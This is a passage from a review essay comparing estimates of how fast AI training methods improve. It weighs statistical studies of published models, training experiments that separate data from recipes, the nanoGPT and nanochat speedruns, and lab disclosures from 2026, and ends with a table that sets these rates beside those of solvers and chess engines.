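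They also estimated k from all models with known compute, which gave 0.22 and a rate of only 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.1× to 6.5×. This k is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the regression attributes some of the effect of the methods to compute. Another variant tracks the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones, and gives about 9× a year. All of these rates come from much the same data.

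Total frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, and the rise in b accounts for a little over half of that. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) puts algorithms' share at perhaps 60–80%. Both figures are well above the 5–40% that Ho and colleagues found for earlier language models. This doesn't show that algorithms have become more important, because capability scores and text-prediction loss may respond differently to compute.

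Reducing capability to a single number can also overstate progress. If one year's new methods make it ten times cheaper to train a model to a given level in programming, and the next year's do the same for mathematics, neither skill has become a hundred times cheaper to train.

### Longer tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of capability, the time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months.

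Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the time horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.454, so ten times more compute made it about 2.8 times longer. The rate of algorithmic progress then follows from a subtraction:

growth of efficiency = (growth of time horizon)/0.454 − growth of training compute.

Growth rates here are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors. A doubling every seven months is a rate of 1.19 a year, and dividing by 0.454 gives a rate of 2.62 for effective compute. If training compute grew by about 3.9× a year, a rate of 1.35, subtracting that leaves 1.27 for better methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 1.265, or 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of about 2× to 37×.

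This estimate includes improvements made after a model's main training run, which Ho and colleagues' first study left out. It is close to that study's figure, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The exponent comes from only two families, including Llama 3.1, which gave the suspiciously high rate in the benchmark study. Most of the time horizons in these families were inferred from other benchmarks rather than measured directly. The curve also flattens somewhat at high compute. If the exponent is smaller for the largest models, the formula attributes more of their progress to algorithms, and 3.5× is too low.

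### Catching up with a level already reached

Two much higher figures, 16× and 60× a year, come from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looked at models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured capability with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each of several scores on the index, Scher listed the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model that reached it. The slope of a line through these models gives a rate.

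| Score reached | Models on the line | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1× |
| 55 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | 5.7× |

The median is 16×. The 60× figure is a weighted average of the logarithms, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, including zero for the three highest scores. The average would be about 25× without the row for a score of 45, where compute fell about 300-fold in less than seven months, or 30,000× when annualised. The median is the more useful summary because such rows hardly affect it.

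Scher calls this "catch-up" progress, meaning progress in reaching a level that an earlier model has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because later developers know that the level is attainable, may know how the first developer reached it, and can train on the earlier model's answers. Progress at the frontier is the extra capability that better methods would give the largest training runs. Measuring it requires knowing how well old methods would have done with far more compute than anyone gave them.

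In the discussion of the post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the benchmark study, argued that the results depended on models like Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models can easily improve on such a starting point. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average was 44×. Shah then withdrew the claim that the results depended on these models, but noted that removing just two models changed the average a good deal.

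Shah and Scher ended up closer than their argument suggests. Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress, and forecast that the least compute needed for a score of 65 would fall from 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to about 3 × 10²³ in the year to September 2026, a factor of 13. Scher also thought this quite likely. Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

### Why the error bars are so wide

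In early 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter. Their error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's best guess, which covers all training, not only the main run, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho says this guess might change from day to day.

An analyst needs a model's release date, its training compute and its score on a test that was in use for years, and few models have all three. Leading developers often keep the compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. In Scher's analysis, some of the early models' scores were also estimates, although restricting the data to models since July 2024 left the median almost unchanged.

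Another problem is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT while using 3% of its training compute, which would usually count as a gain of more than thirtyfold. But training DistilBERT required BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled. Including them changed the estimate from 6× to about 5×, so distillation doesn't explain the high rate in that study. However, developers rarely disclose distillation, so some of the remaining models may also have been distilled.

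Developers can also train models specifically for popular benchmarks, or accidentally include the questions in the training data. Both are more likely with newer models, which makes progress look faster than it is. Ho thinks this justifies only slightly lower estimates, because newer models also do better at tasks that nobody trained them for.

Missing data on post-training probably has the opposite effect. After pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and reason through problems in writing. Ho and colleagues' original study leaves this stage out, and the later ones capture it only in part because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. Post-training clearly matters, since Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in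 September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason.

Anthropic once gave an informal figure of 3× a year for post-training, without explaining it. Multiplying that by 3× for pre-training would give 9× a year, close to Ho's best guess. But part of the improvement from reasoning comes from longer answers, and training compute doesn't include the compute used to generate them.

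Two further comparisons in the review suggest which rates are plausible. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Based on how other GPT models' scores rise with pre-training compute, this implies an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. The second comparison is between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, although the two designs are not very different. Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could produce such a large gain, and suggests that better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of it. Gundlach and colleagues ran training experiments to examine whether gains grow with scale.

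### Amodei's guess and the risk of double counting

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has access to data that outside analysts lack. In a 2025 essay, he guessed that the rate of improvement was "maybe ~4x/year" but gave no calculation. He wrote that leading developers regularly find "compute multipliers", which are often small (about 1.2×), sometimes 2×, and occasionally 10×.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that the figure of 4× a year describes better learning algorithms. That rate would compound to about 16,000× over seven years, and Byrnes takes the claim to imply at least 3,000× even if early progress was slower. But Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core algorithm since 2018 total less than 10×, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself and the correct balance of model size and data. Byrnes acknowledges having no experience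 training language models.

The proposed explanation is double counting. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, but the difficulty of connecting them reduces the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software and bring the share back to 60%, so the company has twice as much usable computation as before. If it records both a doubling of compute and a 1.5× algorithmic gain, it overstates the total gain as 3×. Double counting can also happen when engineers adapt a training method to new chips that do faster, less precise arithmetic, because the growth in hardware performance may already include the saving.

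Amodei's figure of 4× a year may include hardware gains, because he writes that new hardware has the same effect as new ideas. If it does, dividing it by the yearly growth in computing performance per dollar gives the part due to better methods. That part is 3.1× with the Epoch AI growth estimate that Byrnes uses (1.3× a year) and 2.7× with Epoch AI's figure for 2023 to 2025 (1.49× a year). Both results are close to the rate in Ho and colleagues' preprint, but the match could easily be a coincidence because so little is known about what Amodei was counting.

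As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The cost therefore fell by a factor of roughly 600 in seven years, or 2.5× a year. Byrnes suggests that this might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the chips and 8× from better data. Counting only algorithms and data, as a FLOP-based study would, leaves 40×, or 1.7× a year. The breakdown is a guess that fits the total, so it shows only that slow algorithmic progress is compatible with the fall in cost.

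### What falling prices measure

A third figure of about 3× a year comes from *Price of Progress*, a paper by Gundlach and colleagues that Byrnes quotes. It measures efficiency in running models, not in training them, so it doesn't directly confirm the other two. The paper starts from the falling price of getting a given quality of answer and divides out the falling cost of hardware. It uses only openly available models, which limits the effect of competition on prices.

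The compute needed to train a model and the price of running it can change separately. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10²⁵ FLOPs and then distils it into a model a tenth of the size that gives equally good answers. The price per answer may fall about tenfold, but a developer without the large model would still need 10²⁵ FLOPs to reach that level. A new method that halved the large model's training compute would not change its running costs if its size stayed the same. Byrnes thinks that distillation explains most of the fall in prices.

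METR (2026) describes the spending an AI agent needs to reach a fixed score as a measure of cost efficiency, and notes that this figure is finite only for models that can reach the score. Prices therefore track how cheaply people can get existing abilities, which matters to users. The three figures near 3× agree mostly by accident, since Ho and colleagues, Amodei and the price study measured different things.

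### Disclosures in late 2026

Developers could settle some of these questions with their own records, but they have published little that would help. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures: how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. None of them measures how much compute is needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

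AP (2026) summarised a November assessment by METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

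Around the same time, Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it might soon meet its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to meet this threshold, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra argues that Anthropic has already met the threshold.

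If algorithms advanced twice as fast, each year would bring two years' worth of gains, so 6× a year would become 36×, not 12×. But "overall progress" also includes the effect of more compute. Anthropic's threshold excludes a speed-up that comes from compute, but neither it nor AP's summary gives a separate rate for algorithms. These statements are a reason to think that rates estimated from models up to 2025 may be out of date, but they don't provide a new one.

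Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months and calls on them to publish the results. Old inventions whose benefit increases with scale would distort these results less than they distort long-run estimates, because training budgets grow little in the few months between the algorithms being compared.

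In December, Anthropic's chief science officer said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. An upper limit like this can't replace exact figures in a formula such as Ho and colleagues', but it can give a minimum gain when an older and weaker model is known to have used more compute than that limit.

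## Language model training experiments

Researchers can separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs by training models with old and new methods and measuring the compute each one needs. Gundlach and colleagues did this for methods from 2012 to 2023. Two changes accounted for most of the gain they could explain, and both help more as training runs grow. Other experiments also varied the training data, which mattered more than the methods, at least for small models.

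### LSTMs and Transformers

Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates its memory, a fixed-length list of numbers, after each token. To predict "were" in "The letters that my aunt sent from Lisbon were", it has to remember that "letters" is plural while it reads the next six words.

A Transformer can refer back to "letters" directly because its attention mechanism compares each token with all the earlier ones and gives the most weight to those that help the prediction. During training it can also process every position in a text at once, which suits GPUs, whereas an LSTM must process the text in order. Comparisons based on FLOP counts leave out this speedup and capture only the Transformer's better predictions per operation. However, the number of comparisons attention makes grows with the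 square of the text's length.

### Reverting one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and swapped its components, one by one, for older versions. They tried several learning rates for each variant and measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every variant reached. At that loss, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, the models still predict text badly.

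| Newer component | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

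The gains from separate components overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together (word-order encoding, rescaling, inner function and learning-rate schedule), the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55 times. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, they measured a gain of 7.9 times, whereas multiplying gives 21.7 times. They compare reverting one component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in the original Model T. Reverting a single component can therefore exaggerate its contribution.

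The size of the overlap is uncertain. The 1.33× and 7.9× estimates come from curves fitted to many training runs, and individual runs would give 2.7× and 5.9×. Either way, the gains at this scale are far smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues inferred from published models.

### A lead that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, the largest with 20.5 million and 29 million parameters. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute C:

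LSTM: removable loss = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

early Transformer: removable loss = 74.9 · C^(−0.089)

modern Transformer: removable loss = 86.2 · C^(−0.093).

The early Transformer, which has the four reverted components, has an exponent close to the modern Transformer's, so the later improvements help small and large runs about equally. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reduce the removable loss to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. According to the fitted exponents, a tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its lead by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. The lead extrapolated to 2017 training budgets is about 77×.

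The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most additional compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following it would make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each in this case.

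Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much developers would gain by switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's by entering Kaplan's choices into the Chinchilla scaling law. The gain grows with training compute, from about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 3.4× at 10²² and 18× at 10²⁴. This calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

### Rebuilding the total

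At the training budgets of 2023, the gains combine as follows.

| Change | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | Extrapolated from small runs |
| Switch to the Chinchilla balance | 3.7× | Calculated from scaling laws |
| Everything else | 2.6× | Small runs and earlier papers |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

"Everything else" includes a 2× gain from mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total.

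A gain of 3,360× from 2012 to 2023 is 2.1× a year. Ho and colleagues' 22,000× is six or seven times larger, but Gundlach and colleagues left out better data and better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, because they considered the published estimates for these (up to 3× and 1.68×) too uncertain. Including both at full value would bring the total to about 17,000×. The periods also differ slightly. Gundlach and colleagues treat 22,000× as the gain from 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2023, which makes it 3× a year.

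### Fast progress and no progress in the same models

Because the Transformer's lead over LSTMs keeps growing, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers with mixture of experts, trained on budgets that rise about fourfold a year. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at 2× relative to dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token.

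We can check the 63% against the scaling laws. If budgets grow 4.1× a year, the exponents above imply 59% a year for the early Transformer and 73% for the modern one. Gains in integer factoring also depend on scale, but people usually state the length of the number being factored. A figure like "3× a year" for language models comes without a scale, and readers naturally take it to mean a steady supply of new ideas.

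If most of the gain comes from applying two ideas at ever larger scale, measured progress might slow sharply once budgets stop growing. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because growing budgets made those methods worthwhile. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. The experiments can't rule this out, because they test only the methods that people adopted.

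### How far the small runs can be trusted

The 352× figure relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, while the calculation uses a 2023 budget of roughly 10²². An LSTM would need more than a thousand times as much compute to match the Transformer at that budget, so the calculation assumes that the LSTM's curve holds for about eight orders of magnitude beyond the data. Epoch AI's newsletter, which discussed the paper's first version, criticized it for "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude and noted that scale dependence might itself depend on scale.

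Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the difference between the two exponents. When they made the difference 25% smaller or larger while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year. When they changed the exponent without fixing the loss at any measured point, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but the resulting curves no longer matched the experiments they extrapolate from.

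A 25% change is several times larger than the statistical error of the fits. A more serious worry is that the LSTMs were poorly set up. Gundlach and colleagues tuned learning rates for both designs and checked that LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one. But researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The training texts were only 128 tokens each, which probably made the measured gap smaller, since an LSTM's fixed-size memory is a greater handicap in long texts.

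The revised version of the paper also roughly halved the published total for 2012–2023, from 6,930× to 3,360×, though the yearly rate barely changed from the original 2.2×. The first version also gave a total of 21,400×, but for the larger compute budgets of 2025. The finding that a Transformer's lead over an LSTM grows with compute is much better supported than these totals, because the effect already appears within the measured range.

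### A comparison at two model sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already suggested that the Transformer's advantage depends on scale. They wanted to know whether restricting access to chips would stop language models from improving, so they divided improvements into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale. From published translation results, they estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50. The smaller Transformer outperformed the best older English-to-German system with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, and the larger one matched the best older English-to-French system with about a fiftieth of the compute.

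They also ran experiments on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps.

| Change | Their classification | Gain, 50 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (shares stored data to save memory) | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention (skips some comparisons) | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
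| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues interpret these results as supporting their classification. But the combined gain from the "independent" changes fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it depended strongly on scale. If that trend continued, these changes would help little in a large model.

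The figures for the two "dependent" changes also conflict with the paper's definition. In the larger model, both changes reached a lower loss than the unmodified version within the same 50,000 steps. By the paper's method, both gains should therefore be at least 1×, but the paper reports gains below 1×. Sparse attention did much better than its reported gain of 0.96× suggests, with a loss of 3.42 against 3.54 for the unmodified version. This would strengthen the case that its benefit grows with scale, although two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

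FlashAttention rearranges the attention calculation so that the chip spends less time moving data, which a FLOP count doesn't measure. The gain in steps and FLOPs was 1.06× in the smaller model, and there was no gain in the larger one. But training time fell from 106 minutes to 83 in the smaller model and from 484 to 320 in the larger.

### Better data or better recipes

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. In Epoch AI's summary of his argument, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on this data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Millidge also points to the Chinese model Qwen3, which is far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture.

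These examples make the argument plausible, but they don't measure how much compute better data saves. Qwen3 also had much more training compute than Llama 2, and high spending on data shows only that developers value it. Millidge suggested testing the argument directly by training old and new architectures on old and new data.

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public dataset and a published training recipe, which covers the architecture, the optimizer and other settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The datasets run from OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, for which a trained classifier selected the text most likely to improve a model.

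Patel and Han trained models with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, choosing the best model size for each combination of budget, recipe and data. They couldn't compare losses across different training texts, so they compared models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the score of the 2019 version.

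| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | 44× | 1.88× |
| Both, as measured | about 15× | 1.57× |

The gain from data was therefore about three times as large as the gain from recipes. Patel and Han also conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, meaning that a better recipe helps about equally with any dataset, but their own joint measurement contradicts this. If the compute gains were independent, they would multiply to 44×, but the joint rate of 1.57× a year compounds to only 15× over six years. If the new data produced its 12× gain with the 2019 recipe, switching to the 2025 recipe produced only a further 1.25×.

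The evidence for independence is a regression on the test scores of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Adding one effect for the recipe and another for the data explains 88% of the variation. But the interaction can be large even when this percentage is high. Suppose the old recipe and old data score 30, new data alone raises this to 36, a new recipe alone to 33, and both together to 37. The new recipe adds three points with old data and only one with new data, yet adding the two effects still explains 97% of the variation. In the real experiment, each combination had only one run, so there is no way to separate interaction from noise in the remaining 12%.

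Scale dependence could produce the same shortfall. With the 2025 data, a model needs only about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to match the 2019 baseline at 10¹⁹. If new recipes help less in smaller runs, the recipe's gain would shrink once better data had made the run smaller. Patel and Han suspect that their compute budgets were too low to reveal much of what recipes contribute. They think much of the work on models went into making huge training runs possible, by preventing crashes and memory shortages, rather than into saving compute.

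They also expect good data to matter less in large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large one may do better with a bigger and less carefully filtered dataset. The ranking of datasets also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, which includes medical papers, program code and patents, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because OLMES mostly tests ordinary English prose. The order might be different on programming problems.

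The experiment clearly supports Millidge for these small models and tests. It is unclear whether the result holds for the largest models. Because all the datasets are public, the experiment also provides little evidence about the expert-written and synthetic data that Millidge considers most important.

### The race to retrain GPT-2

Two public contests provide further evidence. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can. Everyone uses the same filtered web text and the same type of machine, with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, so neither data nor hardware can explain the gains. Using the same hardware matters because the program that took 45 minutes at the start of the contest took 90 minutes on eight older A100 chips, according to the record list copied on Ecosyste.ms.

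| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| June 2026 | 1 minute 17 seconds |

The NanoGPT speedrun record stood near three minutes until July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months (*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, 2025). The latest time in a post collected by Backlist (2026) is 77.34 seconds, from June 2026. The post credits it to an AI system from the company Recursive.

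From May 2024 to March 2026, contestants made training 31 times faster, or more than sixfold a year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) spreads about the same gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets 1.6× a year. The longer period is the better choice because contestants started from a GPT-2-style program and could apply years of published research at once. METR (2026) classified all 77 records up to March and found that ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7× faster, adapted ideas 3.0×, and ideas invented for the contest only 1.6×. CPLEX's large speedup in 1998 also came mostly from older research.

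Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer FLOPs, and that other software improvements contributed only about 1.1×. The contest may understate the general importance of these other improvements, because its first program already used FlashAttention and other efficient code. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training GPT-2 has become 707 times faster on fixed hardware since 2019. FLOP savings of 1.6× to 1.7× a year would explain only 27× to 41× of that, so the remaining 17× to 26× would have to come from faster arithmetic and fuller use of the chips. Gundlach's estimate of the total, a 75-fold reduction in cost, leaves far less for these two factors to explain.

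The contest's rate of 1.6× a year almost equals the 1.58× that Gundlach interpolates from the LSTM and Transformer experiments for runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Gundlach rightly calls the match "suspiciously close". The experiments' figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to Transformers, while the contest starts with a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85× and the contest's rate implies 6.8×. Some of the contest's tricks may work only for this model size and target. But the speedups were nearly as large in a test with 1.5 billion parameters, so most of the tricks probably carry over to models of that size.

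A separate track of the speedrun counts training steps instead of time, and contestants may change little except the optimizer and its settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours over two weeks to make about 10,000 training runs, and lowered the record by only 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

The other contest is to train nanochat, the model that Byrnes used to break down the 600-fold fall in GPT-2's training cost. Entrants may also change the data, and they aim to match the largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 tests. The $73 run of January 2026 took 3.04 hours, compared with a week for the original GPT-2, according to a post by Karpathy quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). The latest entry in RepoPilot's summary of the project, dated 14 March, took 1.65 hours. Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*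 puts the cost of that run at $48, about 900 times less than in 2019, which is a 2.6-fold fall per year.

The January run can be used to roughly separate the effect of hardware from that of everything else. It took 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, according to the sample output in Mintlify's guide to the contest. OpenAI never published GPT-2's training compute, but 10 to 20 passes through its dataset, the range Gundlach considers, would have taken about 1 to 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

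| Source of the 600-fold cost reduction | Factor | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer FLOPs (data and method) | 22–44× | 1.6–1.7× |
| Cheaper hardware and fuller use of it | 14–27× | 1.5–1.6× |

Gundlach estimates that a dollar bought about 11 times as much peak computing power in 2024 as in 2019. That would leave a factor of 1.2 to 2.5 for fuller use of the chips. If the hardware factor were instead 6, as Byrnes assumes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the factor for fuller use would be 2.3 to 4.5.

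Dividing the FLOP savings between data and method is harder. Karpathy's earlier copy of the largest GPT-2 matched the original on one test, HellaSwag, after training on less than 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, while the original probably took 100 billion. Gundlach attributes much of this saving to OpenAI's many passes through a small collection of data. Gundlach thinks better text alone would have saved a factor of 2 to 4 if the collections had been the same size.

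That is well below Patel and Han's 12×, and repeated data can't explain the difference. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a model with the usual 20 tokens per parameter needs about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the 9 billion in OpenWebText, so even their oldest dataset was large enough for a single pass. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference, because text selected for its educational value helps most on questions that resemble school exams. In nanochat, a change of dataset in March 2026 cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a 1.37× speedup.

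## The rates set side by side

The yearly multipliers in these fields range from 1.06× for the median textbook algorithm on small inputs to 16× for language models matching the performance of older ones. The last column of the table gives statistical intervals for most of the estimates from published image and language results. Studies of solvers and chess engines rarely calculate intervals, so for those the column shows how much the estimate would vary under other reasonable choices, such as a different way of counting unsolved problems. Patel and Han's *pretraining progress is mostly data* has three rows because the experiment separated training recipes from training data.

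| Study | Period | Method | What stays fixed | Yearly multiplier | Interval or spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear programming** | | | | | |
| Bixby | 1988–2004 | Rerun | Optimal answer | 1.66× | 1.55–1.66× |
| Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Rerun | Optimal answer | 1.12× | |
| **Integer programming** | | | | | |
| Bixby, chained | 1991–2007 | Rerun | Optimal answer | 1.90× | 1.30× if compared directly |
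| Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Rerun | Optimal answer | 1.22× | 1.20–1.57× |
| **SAT** | | | | | |
| Grace | 2007–2011 | Competition results | Correct answer | 1.24× | 1.10–1.56× |
| Fichte and colleagues | about 2003–2018 | Old and new machines | Number of formulas solved | 1.22–1.30× | |
| **Chess** | | | | | |
| Grace | four decades to 2013 | Rating lists | Rating | 1.33× | 1.00–2.24× |
| Hippke | 2013–2021 | Matches with unequal time | Even score | 1.54× | |
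| **Median textbook family** | | | | | |
| Sherry and Thompson, 1 thousand items | since 1940 | Theory | Exact answer, worst case | 1.06× | |
| The same, 1 million items | since 1940 | Theory | Exact answer, worst case | 1.15× | |
| The same, 1 billion items | since 1940 | Theory | Exact answer, worst case | 1.28× | |
| **Image recognition** | | | | | |
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Retraining | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | 1.6–1.9× |
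| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | Published results | Accuracy | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| **Language models, published results** | | | | | |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Statistical model | Loss | 2.8× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | to 2025 | Statistical model | Score on many benchmarks | 6× | 2–50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Statistical model | Length of task | 3.5× | 2–37× |
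| Scher | 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at each score | Benchmark score | 16× | 2–200× |
| **Language models, experiments** | | | | | |
| Patel and Han, recipe only | 2019–2025 | Training runs | Test score | 1.24× | |
| The same, data only | 2019–2025 | Training runs | Test score | 1.51× | |
| The same, both | 2019–2025 | Training runs | Test score | 1.57× | |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 2012–2023 | Training runs | Loss | 1.2× | |
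| The same, at 2023 budgets | 2012–2023 | Extrapolation | Loss | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |

Integer factoring is left out because any single rate would depend mostly on the number chosen. In theory, the same invention brought an improvement of 1.02× a year for a 130-digit number and 1.45× a year for a 250-digit number. Factoring records can't be used to choose between these rates because each record was set on a different number.

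### Reruns against training experiments

A training experiment is the closest match to a solver rerun, because in both the analyst runs old and new methods under the same conditions. In small runs, better recipes alone cut training compute by 1.24× a year. Grace found the same rate for SAT solvers, and integer programming solvers have improved by 1.22× a year since 2001 on problems that both generations could solve. Gundlach and colleagues' small runs give about 1.2× a year for the whole step from LSTMs to modern Transformers. These figures agree so closely partly by luck, but they don't suggest that training methods improve unusually fast at small scale.

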